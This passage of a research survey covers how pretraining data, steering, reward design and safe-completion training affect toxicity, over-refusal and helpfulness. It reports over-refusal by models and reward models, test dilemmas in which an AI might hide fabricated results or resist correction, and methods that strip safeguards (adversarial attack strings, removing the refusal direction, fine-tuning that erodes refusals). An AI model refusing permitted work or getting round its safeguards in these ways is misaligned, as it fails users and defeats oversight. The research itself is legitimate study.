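where each $v$ is a direction of length one. A concept at right angles to all the others has an entanglement of 0, and one that shares its direction with another has an entanglement of 1. Three concepts spread evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move closer together, the third can be almost at right angles to both.

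Entanglement matters because developers can steer a model by shifting its activations along a direction. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for religion, steering away from toxicity will also disturb what the model writes about religion. In very small transformers with 12 concepts and four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that rare concepts were more entangled than common ones and became less entangled as their share of the data grew. They reasoned that a model trained on carefully filtered text might have a badly entangled representation of toxicity.

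To test this, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, each on the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens. They added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, raising its share of the data in steps from 0% to 25%, and trained each version twice. C4 is clean only compared with 4chan, since audits have found toxic pages in it.

They then trained probes, simple classifiers that each use the activations of one attention head, a small component of the network, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses only the best 30. Probe accuracy measures how easily toxicity can be read from the activations. It doesn't measure how much toxicity overlaps with other concepts, so the link to the experiment with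 small transformers is an inference.

Without steering, the base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan data rose from 0% to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10%, then rose again but stayed below the level of the steered model without 4chan data. The table compares the models with 0% and 10% 4chan data on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the loss is in nats per token on ordinary web text.

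| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
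| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Steering raises the loss of the 4chan model more, so comparing the two models at the same steering strength favors it, and comparing them at a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering gives the 4chan model a loss of 2.85, and strong steering gives the other model a loss of 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage under steering is therefore less general than the headline result suggests. Li and colleagues also trained their probes on ToxiGen, which may have helped the steering on that test.

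The DPO result may matter more in practice, since developers commonly use preference training. DPO worked much better on the model pretrained with 10% 4chan data, at almost the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning gained very little from the toxic data.

Labelling worked less well here than in the work by Korbak, Shi and colleagues. Li and colleagues also trained models on text labelled with its toxicity, either as a score or in a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post". On ToxiGen these models scored 22.0 and 19.0, far below the untreated model. On RealToxicityPrompts they scored 28.3 and 30.1, hardly better than the untreated model. Their losses were 2.71 and 2.73.

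Li and colleagues also attacked the models with strings of text optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded on the 4chan model and 46% on the other model. The test used only 200 requests, so that difference could easily be chance.

This experiment does not remove the conflict between safety and human text. The base model learns more of the toxic text people write, and steering later moves it further from human text than before. Strong steering raises the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 nats per token, so it gives the correct next token a little over half its previous probability on average. Li and colleagues accept moving the model this far after pretraining because the toxic data makes it easier to control.

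### Adding commentary

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* kept the harmful text and added short reflections on it. A language model read part of each selected document and wrote a first-person comment, guided by a constitution of 35 articles about values such as honesty and autonomy. The selection covered about 10% of all documents. Half of the selected tokens came from documents that SafeLM's classifier had scored 3 or higher, and the other half came from benign documents. Because the classifier often flags harmless text, many of the supposedly harmful documents were probably harmless too.

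The reflections average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training data. Each follows a marker that later opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. The researchers also prevented the rest of the document from drawing on the reflection, and numbered the document's word positions as if the reflection were not there. The model therefore learns to continue a document as its human writer did. In the cycling thread, it would still predict insults 60% of the time, but after the assistant marker it would comment on them. This method changes the model's predictions of human text less than the others described here.

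They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion. At each size, one model had ordinary data and one had no training signal from the documents the classifier had flagged. The others had reflections throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, or both. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

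Every model with reflections resisted attacks better than both the ordinary and the filtered model. Adding the reflections only at the end worked at least as well against attacks as adding them throughout. Early reflections made more difference to moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The larger model with reflections throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, and 19 points less often than the model with late reflections. The ordinary model did best on one kind of risk, resistance to human correction.

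In these tests, the models chose between two written options. The researchers inferred each choice from the probability of each answer, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. These choices are weak evidence of how a model would act over a long task.

Another comparison suggests why removing harmful text may not help. In one of the smaller models, the researchers kept the reflections but gave the model no training signal from the harmful documents themselves. It followed the constitution hardly better than the ordinary model. The model seems to have needed to learn to predict the harmful text as well as see it and learn to judge it. Restricting the reflections to only harmful or only benign documents also weakened the effect.

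When the researchers first released results, for the smaller models only, readers objected that some confidence intervals overlapped, including those for early and late reflections and those for filtered and unfiltered data. The objection was sound, at least for attacks, where the later results no longer favour early reflections. The 18-point difference on the dilemmas is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. But the intervals only reflect variation between test questions, and the researchers don't report repeated training runs of each recipe, so some of the difference may come from chance in training.

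The benefits also depend heavily on post-training. In the main experiments, the fine-tuning answers came from the same language model and constitution as the reflections. With the original answers from public datasets instead, the success rate of attacks on the model with both early and late reflections rose from 12% to 39%. The advantage that early reflections gave on the dilemmas also depended on the matching answers. The researchers call this persona binding, because post-training has to connect the assistant to the character from pretraining. The method therefore changes what safety training can build on but doesn't replace that training.

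Early reflections also gave no clear protection against losing refusals in later training. After the models were trained further on chemistry lessons, plain harmful requests succeeded 20–60% of the time, up from about 2%. SafeLM had kept most of its safety after training on maths problems, so the two projects' results conflict on whether changing pretraining solves this problem. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%. This takes far fewer resources than building a new corpus. The models with early reflections still kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas.

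The models with reflections also lost the most resistance to attack when the researchers removed the refusal direction from their activations. This may be because a cleaner internal representation of harm is easier to target. Li and colleagues' approach would have the same weakness, since somebody else could steer a model towards the direction that developers can easily steer it away from.

### When deletion does work

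In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) found a clear benefit from deleting toxic text. They trained small models to fill in missing words, using about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, speech to children and similar material. A classifier labelled 3.39% of the sentences toxic or hateful. They removed these sentences from one model's training data and had a large Llama model rewrite them for another. For a third model, the control, they instead removed an equal number of non-toxic sentences.

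Deleting the toxic sentences significantly reduced bias and slightly reduced performance on language tests. The control reduced performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much, so the improvement in bias came from removing toxicity rather than from shrinking the corpus. Rewriting slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewritten sentences may have introduced the Llama model's biases.

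Bias here means preferring a stereotypical sentence to one that reverses the stereotype. These models don't hold conversations or refuse requests, and they had no safety training. Trhlik and colleagues repeated another experiment with different random seeds, but they don't report repeating the one in which they deleted toxic text. They recommend using such small models to find promising methods and then checking those methods on larger models.

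The result is compatible with the other experiments, as Li and colleagues' base models also became less toxic when the share of 4chan data fell from 20% to 0%. Deleting toxic text makes a model less likely to reproduce it, which is enough if nobody will train the model further. The disadvantages of deleting it appeared when researchers later steered the model, trained it on preferences or attacked it. They also appear if the model has to recognise abuse, for example to moderate a forum, because Li and colleagues' models did this better with more toxic data.

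Removing dangerous knowledge differs from removing toxicity. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still had little knowledge of the subject after fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about it, and their unrelated abilities did not decline. However, they could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

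*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. The largest filtered models were about as weak on medical text as ordinary models trained with 7,000 times less computing power. The filtered models could still learn to handle medical questions as intended, so limited knowledge of a subject doesn't always prevent later safety training.

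Deletion suits dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to culture a pathogen, because the harm depends on facts that a model can't easily work out for itself. It suits insults less well, because a model that knows ordinary English already has most of the words, and a developer still wants it to know what an insult is. When a developer removes dangerous knowledge from the training data, the data still departs from human text. But the removal mostly affects a narrow range of technical writing, so it would hardly change how a model predicts a forum quarrel.

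### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the best filter for a small model may be wrong for a large one. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five common text-quality filters to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest filter kept about half of the tokens and the strictest about 2%. They trained models of many sizes, often with many passes over the same text, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections.

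The smallest models did better on filtered data. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample, given enough training. They even benefited from extra documents with randomly shuffled words. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto suggest that a large network can keep good and bad data apart, whereas a small one must use the same limited capacity for both. They illustrate this with a simple linear model, which can learn several separate tasks perfectly if it has enough dimensions, but otherwise learns some at the expense of others.

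They estimate that using no filter would become the best choice for 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl once training uses about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, around 2,000 times as many as the largest training run they cite. The estimate extends a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger, and it compares the full collection with only one of the five filters.

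This is evidence against removing badly written text, but it has less to do with safety. The filters in the study select for language and quality rather than harmlessness, and the models had no post-training. The loss on clean text also doesn't show whether a model would insult someone who asked it to settle a quarrel. Mohri and colleagues expect data to do lasting damage when it teaches the wrong answer in the right context, for example that Copenhagen is the capital of France. An insult in a hostile thread is not wrong in that sense, since people do write insults there. A large model could learn to predict such insults without getting worse at predicting encyclopaedia articles, but it would still need something to keep them out of its replies to users.

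Their result fits with Rathi and Radford's finding that removing knowledge becomes more effective at larger scale. A large model learns more from almost any text, so it loses more when a developer removes the only text on a subject.

Li and colleagues' 10% figure is especially hard to apply to large models. In their experiment, 10% was about 2 billion tokens of 4chan. Llama 3, a later family of Meta models, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If even 0.2% of that text was hateful, it contained about 30 billion hateful tokens, well over ten times as many as the training data of Li and colleagues' best model. Large models may therefore already have a clear concept of toxicity without added 4chan data if that concept depends on the amount of toxic text, but they may not if it depends on the proportion. Larger models also have more dimensions, which should reduce entanglement. Li and colleagues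 advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

The evidence on reflections is more encouraging. On the dilemmas, their advantage over ordinary data grew from about 2 points in the smaller models to 18 in the larger ones. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger models were also trained on five times as much data. The two larger models with late reflections also lost a little general ability, which the smaller ones did not. The researchers can't tell whether this was chance or whether the reflections take up capacity that the network would otherwise use for factual knowledge.

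## Whether making a model harmless makes it less helpful

Developers who change the pretraining data still rely on safety training, and its most visible drawback is over-refusal. Over-refusal is one kind of alignment tax, the ability or usefulness a model loses when developers train it to behave as intended. Crude training causes some of this loss, which better methods can reduce. But when the same answer would help both an honest person and a criminal, no training method can remove the loss as long as the model can't tell the two apart.

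*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) collected human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so others could later train on either set alone. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions, varying the number of added safety examples from 100 to 2,000. GPT-3.5 had written the safe answers, most of which were refusals.

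Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made the models substantially safer with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill weeds. This showed up on a separate set of 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but not on the benchmarks, which cover things like physical common sense and school science.

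### How over-refusal arises

Bianchi and colleagues suspect that models trained mainly on unsafe instructions and refusals learn to react to particular words. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of the 20,000 ordinary instructions contain the word "kill", all harmless and answered, and that 5% of the safety examples contain it, all refused. With 100 safety examples, 5 of the 25 prompts containing the word are refused, or 20%. That share rises to 56% with 500 safety examples and 83% with 2,000. A model that relied on the word alone would minimise its loss by refusing at those rates. It could do better by learning what the user wants to kill, but it has only 20 harmless examples to learn that from.

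A model can over-refuse even when a prompt contains no suspicious word. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation, first for helpfulness and then for safety. They then gave it prompts made of random tokens and found that safety training had significantly raised the scores of words that lead to refusals, even though the prompts contained no request.

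Their remedy needs no further training. They use the random prompts to estimate how much safety training has raised each token's logit at each position in the response, and subtract that amount while the model writes. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and adding $b$ to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e^b$.

To see why subtraction can help, suppose safety training adds 3 to the logit of "Sorry" as the first word on every prompt, and another 5 on harmful prompts. Suppose also that the starting model opened with "Sorry" on 1% of harmless prompts and 30% of harmful ones. These figures are again invented.

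| | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 1% | 30% |
| After safety training | 17% | 99.9% |
| After subtracting the general increase | 1% | 98.5% |

Nearly all the damage from the general increase occurs on harmless prompts. The model was already almost certain to refuse harmful prompts, so the extra 3 hardly mattered there. Tran and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments where the correction made the model more helpful and left it about as safe.

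The other changes Tran and colleagues tried gave a worse trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Weakening the KL penalty made the model safer but often less helpful. Longer training also made it safer, though the gains levelled off. Removing 577 preference pairs with doubtful labels, about 2% of the data, made the model markedly safer under the same settings, but it generally lost as much helpfulness as other models that were equally safe. Only one of the published models they tested was safe in every category of harm, and it was less helpful than the model its developers had started from.

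### What the reward models learn

The bias towards refusal may begin in the reward model. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on the helpfulness comparisons from 2022, the harmlessness comparisons, or both. They used three sizes each of two families of small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and trained each model on each dataset with three random seeds.

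Given pairs from *XSTest* that contain a refusal and an answer, the harmlessness models correctly preferred the refusal for 98.7% of unsafe requests, but they also preferred it for 94.2% of safe ones. They had learned to prefer refusals almost regardless of the request, so an assistant trained to score well with them would learn to refuse safe requests too.

Yet the harmlessness models did better on some tests of helpfulness. The table shows how often each kind of reward model preferred the better answer in a pair. Guessing would score 50%. In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked.

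| Test | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, hard set | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Natural instruction-following pairs | 44.4% | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Adversarial pairs written by hand | 65.5% | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| Adversarial pairs using a similar instruction | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers. But a reward model that simply favors plainer answers would also do well on the adversarial pairs, without evaluating their content. The helpfulness models score far below chance on those pairs, so they must be rewarding something in the worse answers, perhaps length or an eager tone. The harmlessness models score far below chance on ordinary answers, so they seem to penalize much the same thing. The result still shows that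 helpfulness data can teach a model to reward answers that only look helpful, so some of the "helpfulness" that safety training removes may not be worth keeping.

The models trained on both kinds of data mostly resembled the helpfulness models on these tests. Tanwar and Atanasova also looked at the pairs that at least one of the two specialised models got right, and found that the mixed model got only 57% of them right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These figures probably overstate how much is lost by mixing the data, because when two models have nearly opposite preferences, one of them will be right about almost any pair, whether or not either has learned anything useful.

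Their analysis of the networks' neurons gives better evidence of interference. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other. These shared neurons were under 5% of the total but strongly affected the scores. Copying their activations into a mixed model moved its scores in opposite directions depending on whether the activations came from a helpfulness model or a harmlessness model. Larger networks have more room to keep the two aims separate, so the conflict may be milder in the reward models developers use today.

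### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Refusal training rewards a model for correctly sorting requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained this way, gave full specifications when the request was worded like an engineering problem but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

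For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with safe-completion training, which judges the response rather than the request. One reward model scores the response's safety, $s$, from 0 to 1, with low-severity violations in between. Another scores its helpfulness, $h$, also from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high $h$ by doing the task or, where the policy forbids that, by explaining the refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product:

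$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose that full instructions in reply to a risky question score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives the instructions and the refusal a reward of 0.1 each, and the overview 0.6. Under refusal training, the overview would have received no reward if the request was labeled "refuse". If OpenAI had added the scores instead of multiplying them, a wholly unsafe but perfectly helpful answer would receive the same reward as a safe but useless one.

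The written policy changed too. Under the old one, the model had to refuse whenever a user sought anything resembling advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model considers whether its response would materially lower the barrier to harm, so it may describe in general terms how car thieves work. It should still refuse if a user states an intention to hurt someone, even when the information itself is harmless.

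Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Their controlled comparison used two models resembling o4-mini that were trained identically except for the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, but those models differ in many other ways, so differences in their results can't be attributed to safety training alone. A reasoning model graded the responses for safety and rated only the safe ones for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4.

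| Type of prompt | Safety, controlled comparison | Helpfulness, controlled comparison | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use (legitimate or harmful) | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model can raise its score by a point or more while still refusing. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3. Safety also fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

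Human reviews give stronger support. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. A good deal of the apparent conflict between safety and helpfulness therefore came from rewarding models simply for refusing.

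The newer models' failures also tend to be less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, including some harmless lookalikes, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that likewise trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

Safe-completion training made the typical response both safer and more helpful, but it can still make a response less helpful to an honest user. When asked the engineering version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template with the figures left blank. Withholding the numbers made the response safer, but a licensed pyrotechnician would have got more help from o3.

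### The Safety Index

Like other benchmarks, tests of over-refusal become less useful over time. A Stanford catalogue now marks *XSTest* as saturated, based on results from 81 models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a broader measure, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether common tricks can get round a model's refusals.

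For each type of harm, the index includes harmful requests and harmless counterparts. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. The choice of weight can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusals count double, the first model scores higher, 92.7 to 91.7. With equal weights, the second scores higher, 92.5 to 89.5.

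Giving refusals extra weight makes sense for the harms Artificial Analysis chose, because nearly everyone condemns them and they have no legitimate use. The company left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. A high score is therefore little evidence of how a model handles legitimate requests from, for example, a virologist or a locksmith.

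Artificial Analysis also does not isolate the effect of safety training. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where separate filters may block a request before it reaches the model or after the model responds, and runs open models locally without such filters. This shows realistically what a determined person could get from each model, but a proprietary model could score well because of a filter rather than its training.

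### When the same answer helps an attacker

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether a good enough AI could avoid the trade-off altogether. In their first example, Claude Opus 5.5 declined to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy. But when the user claimed to be the likely victim and said they wanted to prepare, it listed common tactics with examples of what each might sound like. A bully could get the same list by making the same claim.

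They then asked for an answer that would help the sender only if the sender was sincere. The model replied that no answer can do that, but that writing from the target's side comes close. It recommended steps such as keeping notes and talking to a manager. This advice is of little use to a bully, but it may also be less useful to the victim than the list.

To find out whether the difficulty is fundamental, Mattsson and colleagues model it as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoffs, but in a large game neither may be able to work out the best strategy alone. The AI can, and it gives advice. Because it doesn't know who is asking, any advice available to the defender is also available to the attacker. They prove that these three conditions can't all hold:

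1. The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, the advice still leaves the attacker unable to work out his.
3. Everyone can get the same advice and has what they need to interpret it.

The proof rests on the fact that one side's best strategy gives away most of the other's. Take a guard who can watch only one of two doors. A break-in costs 3 through an unwatched front door and 1 through an unwatched back door, and nothing if she is watching the door the burglar tries. Her best strategy is to watch the front door three-quarters of the time, at random, which keeps her average loss at 0.75 whichever door he tries. Since she sometimes watches each door, the burglar's best strategy must make both choices equally costly for her. If he tries the front door with probability $q$, then

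$$1 - q = 3q,$$

so he should try it a quarter of the time.

The burglar needs no advice in a game this small. In a large game, the hard part is finding out which of the many possible actions matter. The burglar can learn this from the guard's strategy, and then he only has to solve a set of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues assume that the attacker can solve such equations and can also do anything the defender can. If he could solve the whole game unaided, he would already know his best strategy and the AI's advice would make no difference. The result therefore matters only if the standard conjecture holds that solving whole games is harder than solving linear equations, in the technical sense that using many processors at once speeds it up less.

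The theorem is about what the attacker can work out, not how much damage he does. A guard who follows the advice loses 0.75 on average whichever door the burglar tries, so the burglar's best strategy gains him nothing against her, though it does help him against guards who haven't followed the advice. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the trade-off is hard to measure with this model. The model also doesn't rule out that an AI could avoid much of the harm by giving up a little helpfulness.

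Their second model, in which the players lack information rather than computing power, shows that this can happen. There are four equally likely situations. In two of them the defender has a move that wins whatever the attacker does, and in the other two the attacker has such a move. If the AI always announces the situation, each side wins half the time, as they would without the AI. If it speaks only when the defender has the winning move, she wins three-quarters of the time. The attacker can infer from its silence that the situation favours him, but not which of his two moves would win. In other games no such policy exists. For example, when two people search for the same treasure in one of two places, telling both of them where it is doesn't change either person's chances of getting it.

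An AI that tries to help the defender can even leave her worse off. Suppose an attacker can't tell whether the defender is strong or weak, so he settles for a minor attack. An AI that can prove her strength will do so whenever she is strong, because that deters any attack. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. In Mattsson and colleagues' non-zero-sum example, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. She would do better if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing.

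The usual way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to drop the third condition. A developer can vet users, as companies do when they give selected organisations early access to a new model. An assistant can ask follow-up questions that a real victim could easily answer, though attackers can learn to imitate victims. A developer could also make the advice less precise for everyone, but competition for users discourages that.

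### Which costs are avoidable

The theorem applies only when honest and dishonest users want the same thing. Nobody becomes more dangerous by learning how to stop a Python process, so a model that refuses to explain it has made a mistake. The raised probability of refusals on random prompts is also a mistake, since no attacker benefits from an answer to gibberish. Better data and better rewards can reduce such errors, as they did in the debiasing and safe-completion experiments.

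For a request with real potential for misuse, the right policy depends on who sends it. Suppose that a share $a$ of the senders are attackers, that an answer is worth $b$ to each honest sender, and that it does harm $h$ each time an attacker gets it. Answering does more good than harm only if

$$(1-a)\,b > a\,h.$$

If one sender in a thousand is an attacker, answering is better than refusing unless the harm from helping the attacker is more than 999 times the benefit to each honest sender. By this measure, a model should probably answer questions about picking a lock. It should refuse to give detailed instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, even if far fewer senders were attackers. Honest virologists would then be refused too, and retraining won't fix that without some way of recognising them.

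It is unclear how much of the lost helpfulness comes from avoidable errors and how much from this limit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mentions research in which improving safety reduced accuracy, and adds that there is no framework for managing such trade-offs. The controlled comparison at OpenAI suggests that much of the loss was avoidable in models with refusal training, since changing the reward made them more helpful without making them less safe overall.

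### The cost in other languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) found in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that over-refusal reduces helpfulness by different amounts in different languages, which suggests that it isn't entirely a consequence of keeping information from attackers. They tested four open assistants with between 27 and 72 billion parameters on harmless requests that sound risky, in English and in translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared each assistant with a version of itself from which they had removed the refusal direction. The "safety cost" is how often a judge model found the altered version more helpful.

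Two equally good models would each win about half of the comparisons that aren't ties, so the raw number means little unless it is compared with the number for English. Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English. In many of them it also protected less well against harmful answers, which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. In Chinese, the protection was nearly as strong as in English, but helpfulness still fell more in most of the models. Qwen3 seemed to lose little helpfulness in some languages, but only because the safety training hardly worked in them.

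Refusals accounted for most of the loss in helpfulness on the hardest set of requests. On the other two sets, the original and altered models refused at similar rates in most settings, yet the judge still preferred the altered model more often outside English. When both models answered, their answers differed mainly in how practical and complete they were, which studies that count only refusals would miss.

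Removing a refusal direction isn't quite the same as undoing safety training. Kissane and colleagues found that base models can have such a direction too, so the altered assistants may have lost some caution that came from pretraining. In addition to their main test, Yoon and colleagues used matched checkpoints that they put through safety training themselves.

A refusal rate can make a model look safe when it can't write the language well enough to give a harmful answer. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in Hausa, a West African language with more than 200 million speakers. The assistant gave no harmful answers, but 96% of its responses to the harmful prompts were in poor Hausa, and it often failed to engage with the prompt at all.

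They then trained it on translated safety data, using either 3,000 examples that people had corrected or the same 3,000 plus 7,000 uncorrected ones. No version gave a harmful answer, so the table shows only the other measures. The last two measures run from 0 to 100, with half marks for partly helpful or medium-quality responses.

| Training in Hausa | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of refusals |
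|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Supervised, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, 3,000 examples, then DPO | 11.0% | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples, then DPO | 11.0% | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Supervised training taught the model to refuse in better Hausa, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests, as one would expect from fine-tuning only on prompts from a safety dataset. After preference training, every measure in the table was back near its value before any Hausa training, so this stage may simply have undone the supervised one. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude instead that preference training taught the model when to refuse. But the refusal rate on harmful prompts was 100% throughout, so it can't show whether the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

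### How much of the cost comes from human text

Little of the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness comes from the conflict between safety and human text. People who ask how to kill weeds usually get an answer, so a model that refuses is both less helpful and further from human text. Kissane and colleagues' base models refused about 3% of harmless requests. An assistant that refuses 40% of them is at least 0.75 nats from such a model on those requests, and this difference does not make it safer.

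The evidence on causes also suggests that post-training affects whether a harmless model stays helpful. The refusals that Tran and colleagues found on random prompts appeared after safety training. OpenAI's two controlled models were pretrained on the same corpus but differed in helpfulness because of their rewards. SafeLM's over-refusal fell by about half when other researchers gave the same base model different post-training.

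The dual-use limit depends on what people can do with an answer, so even a model trained only on chemistry textbooks, with no insults in its data, would face it. Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from the corpus, but then the model can't help chemists who need that knowledge for legitimate work.

Pretraining data matters more for languages such as Hausa, where the model writes poorly, probably because it was trained on little Hausa text. Removing harmful pages would not fix this shortage.

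That leaves requests for the harmful text itself. A novelist may want a convincing bigot, and a user may want a cutting comeback for the cycling forum. Both want the model to write as some people really do, and safety training makes it less likely to do so.

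## Whether assistants still predict how people speak and act

Many researchers want a model that can stand in for anybody. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) lists possible uses such as simulating patients for trainee psychiatrists, simulating pupils to test a curriculum, and forecasting public reactions to a policy before it takes effect. A simulated pupil has to get fractions wrong in the way that real pupils do, and a simulated electorate has to disagree. These researchers need distributional fidelity, meaning answers that vary as real people's do, so an assistant that gives correct and considerate answers may serve them worse than the base model it came from.

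### Opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made an early test of this. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answers with the shares of respondents who chose them. Most answers lie on a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so the researchers used the Wasserstein distance $W$, which counts how much probability would have to move and how many steps along the scale. With $N$ possible answers, the match is

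$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

which is 1 when the two distributions are identical.

Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study resembled the public as a whole more closely than any of the models did. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback generally resembled the public less than its base models did, as this comparison of two of the models shows.

| Respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
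|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. The shift is only relative. Text-davinci-003 matches very liberal respondents less well than davinci does, but the drop is smaller than among conservatives. AI21's tuned model hardly moved, scoring 0.804 with moderates against 0.810 for its base model.

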